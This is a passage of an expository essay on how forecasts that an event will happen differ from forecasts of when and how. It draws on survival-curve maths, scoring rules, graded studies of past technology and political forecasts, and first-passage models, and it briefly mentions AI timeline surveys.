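# Forecasting that an event will happen versus when and how it will happen

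## How does forecasting that something will happen differ from forecasting when and how?

A forecast can cover whether an event will happen, when it will happen, and how. People who forecast technology, markets or wars often claim to know that something will happen while admitting that they do not know when or how. For example, an investor may expect a crash without naming the month, or a general may expect to win without knowing how long it will take. Such claims can be justified, because strong forces sometimes push a process towards one outcome while accidents determine the details. They also deserve some suspicion, because a forecast with no date is hard to prove wrong. Distinguishing well-founded forecasts from those that are merely hard to disprove requires a few simple statistical tools.

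An engineer who says that a steel road bridge will need replacing has made an outcome forecast, which is a claim that an event will happen (or, in a contest, that one side will win), with no date or mechanism. If she adds "by 2045", a range of years, or a probability for each year, she has made a timing forecast. If she says that road salt will corrode the deck until it can no longer carry lorries, she has made a mechanism forecast, which is a claim about how the event will come about or what will cause it.

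She can be right about one part and wrong about another. The bridge may need replacing in 2045 because a barge struck a pier, or because of corrosion, but not until 2080. Or the council may build a bypass and keep the old bridge as a footpath that never needs replacing, and then even her outcome forecast would be wrong. That would be hard to prove to her, because her bare claim is an open-ended forecast, meaning one with no deadline. She could still answer "not yet" in 2100, since the passing of time alone can never refute it.

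### A forecast as a curve

Write F(t) for the probability that the event has happened by time t. The curve starts at zero and can only rise or stay flat, since whatever has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The level at which it finally settles is the probability that the event ever happens. Call that level p. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write the curve as a product:

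F(t) = p × F₀(t)

Here F₀(t) is the probability that the event has happened by time t, given that it happens at all. They study cancer trials, where some patients relapse and others never will, but the same algebra applies to bridges. The outcome forecast is p, the level at which the curve ends, and the timing forecast is F₀, the shape of its rise to that level. Statisticians call a curve that ends below 1 "improper". *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) explains that the probabilities add up to 1 again if "never" is counted as a possible date.

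Two such curves can both end at 0.95 even though the median date, given that the event happens, is 5 years away in one and 50 in the other. Suppose the fast curve covers half of its remaining distance to 0.95 every 5 years, and the slow curve does so every 50 years. The fast curve then reaches 0.48 in year 5 and 0.89 in year 20. The slow curve reaches only 0.06 in year 5, 0.23 in year 20 and 0.48 in year 50, and it takes 200 years to reach 0.89. Two people with these forecasts agree on how likely the event is to happen eventually, but they should make very different plans.

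They should also react differently to waiting. If t years pass without the event, the probability that it will ever happen falls from p to (p − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)). After 20 years without the event, the holder of the fast curve should drop from 95% to about 54%, and the holder of the slow curve only to about 94%. If a forecaster gives only p, nobody can work out how far it should fall, so an outcome forecast needs at least a rough timing forecast before the years of waiting can count as evidence against it.

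Medical statisticians meet the same difficulty in their data. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues use a leukaemia trial that followed patients for about seven years. Over the full period, the curve of patients free of relapse, death or failed treatment levels off, with no events for more than a year before the end, which suggests that some of them are cured. When the same data stop at one year, the curve is still falling, and doctors cannot tell a patient who will never relapse from one who has not relapsed yet. Because a trial has many patients, a plateau can appear if the doctors wait, but a one-off event has no such curve, so forecasters have to estimate its p from comparable past cases or from an argument.

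Some real forecasts are already split this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, though medians of separate answers need not multiply exactly. A reader who takes "median 2050" to mean an even chance of AGI by 2050 has therefore misread the forecast by several years.

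The curve F(t) is a good way to write down a forecast, but few forecasters have an exact one in mind, so its shape can be much less settled than the formula implies. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey, found that asking by which year an event reaches a given probability produced different forecasts from asking how probable it is by a given year, although a consistent forecaster would take both answers from the same curve.

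Each mechanism is a separate route by which the curve can rise. Suppose that corrosion, floodwater scouring the foundations, and a ship collision would each, acting alone, have a 60% chance of eventually making the bridge need replacement. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a review of such methods, sets out the rule for combining independent causes: the chance that the event never happens is the product of the chances that each cause never brings it about. For the bridge, that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. The bridge therefore has about a 94% chance of eventually needing replacement, although no single cause has more than a 60% chance of bringing that about.

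This is a defensible way to say "I don't know how, but it will happen", but it depends heavily on the routes being independent. If one obstacle, such as the bypass, would block all three routes, the probability falls below 94%. If the routes always succeed or fail together, it is 60%.

### The advantage of leaving things out

A bridge cannot be more likely to need replacing by 2030 than to need replacing at all, because every future in which it needs replacing by 2030 is also one in which it needs replacing. For the same reason, it cannot be more likely to need replacing because of corrosion than to need replacing for any reason. Both claims follow from logic alone. Two things together are never more probable than either one alone, a principle that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

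Tversky and Kahneman also showed how readily people break this rule. In 1982 they asked one group of students for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America the following year that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average answers (geometric means) were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake. Participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, gave a probability of 0.14% to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and 0.47% to the same break accompanied by a Russian invasion of Poland. A plausible cause made the event easier to believe in, even though such details "can only lower probability", as Tversky and Kahneman remark.

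A forecaster who leaves out how and when an event will happen is somewhat less persuasive but more likely to be right, without having learned anything. Economists have a joke about this, and Barry Popik's *Never put a number and a date in the same sentence* traces several versions of it. Robert Dye, then chief economist of Comerica Bank, explained in 2017 that if he predicts growth of 2.5% without saying when, he will probably be accurate at some point.

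Suppose a forecaster publishes ten predictions, each naming an event, a date and a route, and someone who can look back on all of history marks them. He scores 8 out of 10 for events that happened at some time, 4 for events that happened by the stated date, and 2 for events that came about by the stated route. Whoever made these predictions, the date and route scores could not have exceeded 8, because the other two events never happened. The lower scores therefore don't show on their own that he is worse at predicting dates and routes than outcomes.

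What would a naive guesser have scored? That depends on the events, so some assumptions are needed:

| Marked on | Forecaster | Assumption about the events | Naive guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 8 of 10 | 80% of such events happen eventually | about 8 |
| Date | 4 of 10 | 10% happen within such a period | about 1 |
| Route | 2 of 10 | each of the 8 had four equally plausible routes | about 2 |

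On these assumptions, the 8 is no evidence of skill, because anyone who answered "yes, eventually" ten times would have matched it. The 2 is no evidence of skill either. The 4 does suggest skill, because if the ten events are independent, luck alone would produce four or more hits on dates only about once in 80 tries. The forecaster's evident skill is in timing, even though his raw score there looked poor.

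The verdict depends on the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in comparable past cases. The table uses 80%. Had it been 30%, eight or more hits on outcomes would happen by luck only about once in 600 tries, and the forecaster would deserve real credit. The base rate depends in turn on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. The engineer's forecast could be compared with all road bridges, or only with steel ones on salted roads. Each choice gives a different base rate, so whoever chooses has some room to make the forecaster look better or worse. Whichever class is used, an outcome forecast shows skill only if it does better than the base rate, or better than a rival forecast about the same events.

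In practice, nobody can look back on all of history, so the two events that never happened would appear in the forecaster's record as "not yet", and he could truthfully report eight successes and no failures. CXO Advisory's summary of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on expert judgement lists "off on timing" among the defences that experts offer for failed predictions.

Loose wording can also make a forecast hard to judge, even when it gives a date. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. He also found that most past long-range forecasting exercises offered no baseline for comparison, so nobody can now tell how hard the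 questions were.

### Measuring skill

In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results for 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", of which 96.6% were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a baseline of forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct in 98.2% of cases (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

Gilbert then proposed subtracting the successes expected by chance. Finley had issued 100 tornado warnings, and tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so warnings issued at random would have been correct about two times. Finley's were correct 28 times, which shows that he had skill, but the percentage he published did not measure it.

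Forecasts given as probabilities need other measures. One is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If someone gives each of ten events a 90% chance, about nine should happen; if only seven do, the forecaster is overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when political experts were 90% confident of something, it happened more like 70% of the time. Good calibration alone proves little, however. In Muehlhauser's example, a person who says "50%" before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated without any insight into coins.

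A good Brier score is harder to get. Brier (1950) proposed the score for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its usual modern form, it is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens (a gap of 0.2) and 0.64 if it does not (a gap of 0.8), while answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

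Brier scored ten actual rain forecasts from a period when it rained on three of the ten occasions. On the modern scale, which halves his original figures, the forecaster scored 0.095. Forecasting the base rate of 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the forecaster knew something about which days would be wet. Brier advised forecasters without such knowledge to state the base rate.

If the forecaster put 95% on each of the ten events above happening eventually, and eight did, his score is about 0.18. A guesser who put the base rate of 80% on each one scores 0.16 and beats him, although both expected every event to happen. Somebody has to set a deadline before these scores can be calculated, because the two failures must be recorded as 0 and an open-ended forecast never definitely fails.

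Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that smarter-than-human AI is coming and would be lethal to humanity, apply this distinction to AI. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes "easy calls and hard calls" and counts the date of AI's arrival as a hard one. They cite as a precedent the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped to warn the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

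Szilard was right, but he is a single case, remembered because he was right. Muehlhauser complains that both sides of the debate over long-range forecasting argue from such examples, with optimists listing hits and pessimists listing failures. We still need to know whether people foresee outcomes better than dates and mechanisms once the built-in advantage of undated claims is removed. If they sometimes do, we also need to know whether the claim that superhuman AI would eventually gain the upper hand over humanity is a forecast of that kind.

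## How accurate are long-range forecasts when someone checks them?

A few researchers have graded old forecasts. The most useful of these studies record both whether the predicted event ever happened and whether it happened near the predicted date. They are the closest we have to a direct test of whether people predict outcomes better than dates.

### Experts on "if", trends on "when"

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) provides the best support for the distinction between forecasting that an event will happen and forecasting when. Fye and colleagues compared technology forecasts on nine attributes and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate forecasts, while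 asking experts for their opinion produced the most forecasts of events that came about. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Events happened earlier than forecast about as often as they happened later.

If this is right, it may be reasonable to believe a specialist about what will happen even when her predictions of when are inaccurate. The reliability of the finding depends on which forecasts the team collected and how they scored them.

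The article grew out of a project by the Tauri Group, a consultancy, for the US Department of Defense. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) traces it to a 2011 analysis of about 300 forecasts. Mullins, who co-wrote the article, enlarged the collection in a 2012 report. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) gives the counts for that report. The analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, and 2,092 were specific enough to assess. They could check 1,055 of these against later evidence. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and six of the eight methods did better than a random guess.

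The team called a forecast "realised" if the event had happened at any time, and a "success" only if it had also happened close enough to the predicted date. They allowed more tolerance for longer forecasts. Under the rule Mullins describes, the event must fall within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event must fall inside it.

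The analysts only included forecasts with a time frame and discarded phrases such as "in the future" as too vague, so they never tested an open-ended forecast. Their "realised" mark shows how dated forecasts do when the grader ignores the date. Open-ended forecasts would probably do worse, since people who commit to a year have usually thought about the obstacles.

### The same marks on longer forecasts

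In 2018 Mullins repeated the exercise on forecasts of ten years or more, this time covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Muehlhauser commissioned the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Mullins took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and could verify 435 of them. She excluded 12 with extreme date errors from her statistical analysis.

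In total, her figures for the rest show that about 56% of the forecast events had happened at some time and about 36% had happened on time. Accuracy varied widely by method. The table leaves out two methods with eight forecasts or fewer, and the percentages are calculated from her counts.

| Method | Forecasts | Happened at all | Happened on time | On time, among those that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
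| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 73% |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% | 60% |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 65% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% | 63% |
| Expert sourcing | 58 | 33% | 17% | 53% |

Experts came last on both measures, the opposite of what Fye and colleagues found for predicting whether an event will happen. However, nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single document, a 1964 study by Gordon and Helmer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A different panel in a different year might have done much better. So the 2018 figures don't refute the earlier finding, but they make it hard to treat as a general rule that experts are better at predicting whether an event will happen and trend-based forecasts are better at predicting when.

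The earlier finding may also partly reflect the kinds of claims each group makes. Experts giving their opinion often predict that some device will exist, while trend analysts predict that a quantity will reach a stated level. The first kind of claim is more likely to come true eventually, so experts could score well on whether an event happens without knowing more than trend analysts do.

Mullins found no overall bias towards early or late dates, which agrees with the earlier work. Among events that did happen, quantitative trend forecasts missed the date by an average of 5.4 years and expert forecasts by 10. The expert forecasts, however, put events about six years too late on average.

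She also found that forecasts of ten years, of 11 to 20 years and of more than 20 years were on time about equally often (34%, 33% and 37%). The longer forecasts did as well partly because the tolerance grew with the length of the forecast. A 10-year forecast counted as on time if it was off by no more than 3 years, while a 30-year forecast could be off by 9.

Mullins compared these rates with how often a random guess would succeed. Her guesser picks a forecast length between 1 and 36 years, and the event is equally likely to fall in any of 59 years. The guesser succeeds 21% of the time, compared with 49% for quantitative trends and 17% for expert sourcing. Mullins lists as a key finding that every method beats an uninformed guess, even though expert sourcing scored below the guesser. She tested only whether each method did significantly worse than the guesser, and failing to show that the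 experts did worse is not evidence that they did better.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright had a panel grade all of them for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002).

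*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds graded each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant "Not Yet", a 4 meant plainly wrong, and a 5 meant the prediction left the judge wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright averaged the eight marks and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

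The judges gave their best marks to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. They gave their worst marks to forecasts of human hibernation, mining and excavation with nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

The "Not Yet" grade is unusual because it allows for a forecast that missed its date but could still come true. It also makes the average harder to interpret. If four judges thought a prediction remarkable and four thought that it had not happened yet, its average would be exactly 2 and it would count as accurate. A forecast that all eight marked "Not Yet" would score better than one that all eight thought plainly wrong, although neither event had happened by 2000.

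Accuracy depended on the subject. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications passed, against fewer than half in the other fields. Albright attributes this to trends that forecasters could already see in 1967. The components of computers and communication systems had been getting better and cheaper for years, and continued to. Accuracy varies as widely in other scored collections. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* describes work by George Wise, who in 1976 sorted old forecasts into 18 areas of technology. The share that proved right ranged from 18% in housing to 78% in the best area.

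Kahn and Wiener's list did poorly overall, despite good results in one field, because they had sounded so sure of it. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to happen. If they had given each a 92.5% chance and 45 happened, their Brier score would be about 0.47, where lower is better. Even giving each a 65% chance would have scored about 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance.

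Muehlhauser concedes that the book is ambiguous, since it also disclaims any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future. But after its main list of 100 possibilities, it gives 25 "less likely" ones, which it calls even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one in favour, or about 83%. Anything on the main list should therefore have been more probable than that, so the charge of overconfidence seems fair.

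### How the marking rule changes the score

People who grade individual futurists have reached opposite verdicts. In 2022 Arb Research, a research consultancy, scored old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for Holden Karnofsky, who judged the record acceptable. The programmer Dan Luu scored other futurists in the same year and judged their record poor. They were grading different people, so both could be right. But graders can also disagree this much about the same predictions, simply by marking them under different rules. Three forecasts from Mullins's collection show how:

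| Forecast | What happened | By the date? | Within 30%? | At all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972: carbon dioxide in the air will reach 380 parts per million by 2000 | It passed 380 in about 2005 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1964: soldiers will use a light rocket-type weapon by 1984 | The US Army had the bazooka in 1942 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1975: an advance in sensors around 1987 | It came in 2016 | No | No | Yes |

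A grader who asks whether the event had happened by the stated date would pass only the bazooka forecast. Under the 30% rule, only the carbon dioxide forecast passes, because it looked 28 years ahead and could therefore be off by a little over eight years. A grader who ignores dates would pass all three, so the same forecaster could honestly report a success rate of 33% or 100%, depending on the rule.

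The bazooka forecast deserves no credit under any sensible rule, since the weapon was already 22 years old when the forecasters wrote. Mullins's analysts suspected that they had misread it. Muehlhauser attributes such cases to Mullins's decision to read every forecast as a claim that an event will first occur in about a given year. Under that reading, a forecast that a condition will hold in 2000 fails if the condition already held in 1970. Mullins set aside 12 forecasts for extreme date errors. For nine of them, the event came decades too early, and five of those nine events had happened before the forecast was made. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

 

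Vague wording gives the grader even more freedom. The RAND forecasters of 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how often a forecast had to be right to count as reliable. They also expected automation to advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else.

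Wording that allows several readings can greatly change how often a prediction is graded as correct. Suppose a prediction has three reasonable readings, each with an independent 40% chance of coming true. A generous grader who accepts any of them will pass the prediction about 78% of the time, while a strict grader who requires all three will pass it about 6% of the time. Real readings overlap, so the true gap is narrower, but each extra reading still helps the forecaster if the grader is generous. The most generous grader is usually the forecaster. The futurist Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions and counted 78% as exactly right and almost all the rest as close. He decided both how to read each sentence and what counted as close, so the figure is weak evidence of his accuracy until people with no stake in the result grade the same list.

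Words such as "likely" cause a similar problem. Mullins and her analysts used a fixed lexicon to interpret vague terms consistently. They took "soon" to mean one to five years and "significant" to mean more than 15%. They treated "will", "should", "likely" and "probably" alike, as predictions that the event would occur, and excluded forecasts that something "may" or "could" happen. As a result, a forecaster who thought an event 65% likely was penalized as much for being wrong as one who was certain. Muehlhauser found that most long-range forecasters gave no probabilities at all, so nobody can measure their calibration.

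He gives several other reasons why the old records teach so little:

- Some precise forecasts are hard to check. One forecaster predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources covered other years and left the graders to guess.
- The forecasters had little reason to care about accuracy. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever went back to mark them.
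- Researchers did not assign methods at random, so a method may look good only because people used it on easier subjects. In Mullins's collection, for example, the economy forecasts did worst (18% on time), and only a tenth of them used quantitative methods.

Muehlhauser thinks these limits also affect Albright's study, the work of Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti's *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), which graded forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. He makes a partial exception for Philip Tetlock, who wrote his questions before the events and had forecasters state probabilities.

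### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock's 2005 book covered mainly political forecasts made one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, or to beat base rates on questions such as changes of leader or policy. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy had declined "toward chance" by five years out. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than that phrase had led him to expect.

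He also reports results from Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance at picking the right side. The best forecasters, called superforecasters, did clearly better, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. But most of these questions ran for less than six months, so the results can't be used to judge forecasts made ten years ahead.

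*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) checks forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 as a small side project of the original research. The last deadlines had passed by 2022. Forecasters gave the probability that each of a list of countries would openly declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered questions about border changes and secessions. Each set of answers gives three points on the curve F(t), the probability that the event happens by time t.

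Tetlock and colleagues chose nuclear status and borders to give the forecasters a fair chance, because both change slowly and researchers know some of the warning signs. They left out countries such as Iceland, where forecasting would have been too easy. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

The table compares the average Brier scores with the score from always forecasting the overall frequency of change. This is a demanding comparison because nobody knew that frequency in advance.

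| Subject | Forecasters | Brier score | Score from stating the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 0.078 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 0.076 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Borders | Others | 0.092 | 0.128 |

On the nuclear questions, the specialists cut the error by more than half and the other forecasters by about a quarter. On the border questions, both groups improved on the frequency by about a quarter, and the specialists had no advantage. Error grew about two and a half times as fast with each added year on the border questions as on the nuclear ones.

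A companion article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, instead measures the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that happened than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When ranking countries on the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists scored 0.97 and the others 0.89. The specialists' lead grew as the deadline moved further away.

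This is the best evidence in any of these studies for skill at predicting outcomes, but it is limited. There were 13 forecasters in 1988, including four nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, including 11 specialists. All the nuclear changes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round small risks down, so 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also found that the specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if a nuclear war had broken out. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, welcomes its systematic approach but notes that it covers only two slow-moving topics.

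### Did they foresee outcomes better than dates?

In Mullins's 2018 collection, 56% of the forecast events happened and 36% happened on time. The second figure could not have been higher than the first, since any event that happened on time also happened. We therefore can't conclude from the gap alone that timing is harder to forecast, and each figure needs its own comparison.

Mullins's random guesser is a rough baseline for the accuracy of forecast dates. It scores 21% on events that are certain to happen sometime in the 59 years, so the fair comparison is with the forecast events that did happen. About 64% of those happened on time, three times the guesser's rate. Muehlhauser does not find this baseline convincing, and he has a point, since anyone could have forecast population by extending the existing trend. The forecasters had some ability to predict dates, though they may have had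 little skill beyond following trends.

The 56% for outcomes has no baseline, because nobody knows what share of similar events happen. It could reflect deep insight or a habit of choosing safe predictions. Mullins also notes that her collection contained no forecasts that an event would not happen. Without such forecasts, a grader can't tell whether forecasters can distinguish events that will happen from events that won't. Gilbert could measure Finley's skill at forecasting tornadoes because Finley had also forecast days without them.

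Kahn and Wiener came closer to providing a test by listing a hundred very likely innovations separately from 25 less likely ones. If a much larger share of the first list had come true, that would have been evidence of skill at predicting whether an innovation would happen, but Albright graded only the first list. He found that the computing forecasts on it succeeded far more often than the rest. He credits this to steady trends in cost and performance, which help forecasters predict when something will happen as well as whether it will.

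Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts in which people gave high probabilities to some countries and zero to others. The specialists on nuclear weapons clearly knew something about which countries would acquire them. Building them takes years of visible work, though, and even those signs could mislead. Tetlock and colleagues name North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya as countries with weapons programmes under way. Someone who had forecast that all five would eventually test a bomb would have been right about two by 2022, and could still say "not yet" about the other three.

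## Why can a crossing be near certain while its date stays uncertain?

Kahn and Wiener did well on computing because its components had been getting better and cheaper for years. Many outcome forecasts likewise rest on the expectation that a rising quantity will one day pass some level that matters. Mathematicians have studied a simple version of this problem for more than a century. Their work on the first-passage time, which is when a randomly moving quantity first reaches a given threshold, shows how a forecaster can be almost sure of a crossing and still have little idea of its date.

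For example, the surface of a deep lake with no outlet might lie 10 metres below a road. The surface rises by an average of m metres a year, which is its drift. Wet and dry years add random changes with a standard deviation, or volatility, of s = 2 metres a year. Water from a wet year stays in the lake, so these random changes accumulate. The road floods once the lake has risen by a = 10 metres.

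The chance per year that the road first floods after t years is:

f(t) = a / (s√(2πt³)) × exp(−(a − mt)² / (2s²t))

Statisticians call this the inverse Gaussian distribution. *First-passage time of a Brownian motion* (2023) traces it to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger in 1915, and *Inverse Gaussian Distribution, Introduction and Applications* (2025) gives the form above, which includes the volatility. Simple arguments lead to the formula's main consequences.

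### Rising, level and falling lakes

Suppose first that the lake rises by an average of 1 metre a year. Over t years this drift adds t metres, while random variation between wet and dry years typically raises or lowers the level by about 2√t metres. After 4 years both come to about 4 metres. After 100 years the drift has added 100 metres and the random variation only about 20 either way, so the lake will eventually reach the road with probability 1.

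On the day the road floods, the lake has risen exactly 10 metres. Random changes average out to zero, so the average wait is the time the drift alone takes to raise the lake that far, which is a/m = 10 years. Over 10 years, random changes typically move the surface by about 6.3 metres. The drift takes a year to cover each metre, so the standard deviation of the date is about 6.3 years. In general, the variance of the date is a·s²/m³.

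With a drift of 0.25 metres a year, the crossing is still certain, but the mean wait is 40 years and the standard deviation is about 51 years. Cutting the drift to a quarter makes the mean wait four times as long and the standard deviation eight times as large.

A lake with no drift also reaches the road with probability 1. Its surface starts 10 metres below the road and is as likely to rise 10 metres first as to fall 10. If it falls, the road is 20 metres above it, and it has an even chance of rising 20 metres before falling another 20. The chance that the road is still dry halves with each round, so it shrinks towards zero. But each round covers twice the distance of the one before, which takes random changes four times as long. The rounds last 25, 100 and 400 years on average, and so on. Multiplied by the chance that they are needed, they add 25, 50 and 100 years to the mean wait, and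 each later round adds twice as much as the one before. The mean is therefore infinite, although the median is only about 55 years.

If the lake is falling by 0.25 metres a year, it may never reach the road. To rise 10 metres, it has to rise one metre ten times, and each metre has the same chance of about 88.2%. Multiplying those ten chances together gives about 29%. The general formula is exp(−2a|m|/s²). Insurers use the same result to calculate the risk of ruin, as in *Ruin probability with Parisian delay for a spectrally negative Lévy risk process* (2010). An insurer with a reserve of 10 that grows by 0.25 a year, with a volatility of 2, has a 29% chance of ever running out of money.

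| Drift (metres a year) | Chance of ever flooding | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | year 4 | year 8 | year 18 |
| 0.25 | 100% | year 7 | year 23 | year 92 |
| 0 | 100% | year 9 | year 55 | about year 1,580 |
| −0.25 | 29% | year 15 | never | never |

A forecaster who knows the exact drift and volatility of the lake rising by 0.25 metres a year can be certain that it will flood, but still has to allow for a wait of anywhere from 7 to 92 years. More research would not narrow this range, because it comes from future weather.

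Whether the crossing is certain depends on the sign of the drift, while the date depends on the drift's size but not its sign. Among falling lakes that reach the road, the dates follow the same distribution as for lakes rising at the same speed, with half of the floods in the first 23 years. In the terms used earlier, F₀(t) is identical and only p differs, at 1 for the rising lake and 0.29 for the falling one. The flood dates alone therefore can't show which lakes had been rising.

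### Estimating the drift

So far the drift has been known, but forecasters usually have to estimate it. Suppose the lake rose 5 metres over the past 20 years. The natural estimate is 5/20 = 0.25 metres a year. Its standard error is s/√T, where T is the number of years, or about 0.45, which is larger than the estimate. A lake with no drift would rise by 5 metres or more in 20 years about 29% of the time.

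Taking readings daily instead of yearly would measure the volatility very well, but it would not improve the estimate of the drift, which uses only the first and last readings. That estimate improves only with a longer record. It would take 256 years of records to put a drift of 0.25 two standard errors above zero. Since the average wait for the flood is 40 years, the road would probably be under water long before anyone could tell from the records that the lake was rising. For a drift of 1, 16 years would be enough.

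This uncertainty lowers the chance of a crossing and also makes its date harder to predict. Suppose a forecaster's belief about the drift is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.447. The chance that the lake ever floods the road then falls from 100% to about 82%. The drift has a 71% chance of being positive, in which case the flood is certain. In the other 29% of cases, the drift is negative but the lake still reaches the road about 38% of the time, which adds another 11 percentage points. If the mean were 1 with the same standard deviation, the chance of a flood would stay above 99%.

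To be sure that a slow trend will cross a threshold, a forecaster therefore needs evidence beyond the trend itself. For example, if a glacier upstream is melting into the lake, a geologist has a reason besides 20 noisy readings to expect the water level to rise on average.

### Ceilings, new regimes and moving thresholds

Real lakes spread as they rise, and a larger surface loses more water to evaporation. The drift may therefore shrink to zero before the water reaches the road, and after that only an unusual run of wet years can flood the road. It is hard to tell from early readings whether a lake will level off, because its rise can look the same at first either way.

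The drift can also change abruptly, and when something might stop the rise, the size of the drift affects whether the lake floods as well as when. Suppose engineers might one day build a pumping station that holds the lake at whatever level it has reached. Suppose also that the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the station is built given that it has not been built yet, is 5% a year. The chance of a flood then falls from 100% to about 63% for the lake rising by 1 metre a year, and to about 34% for the one rising by 0.25 metres a year, because the slower lake leaves the engineers more time.

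The threshold may move as well. If the council raises the road by half a metre a year, only the difference between the two speeds matters. A lake rising by 1 metre a year will still flood the road, but after 20 years on average instead of 10. A lake rising by 0.25 metres a year now falls behind the road by 0.25 metres a year, so its chance of ever reaching the road is 29%. A forecaster who has measured only one of the two speeds doesn't know whether the gap tends to shrink or grow.

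### Global warming and 1.5 °C

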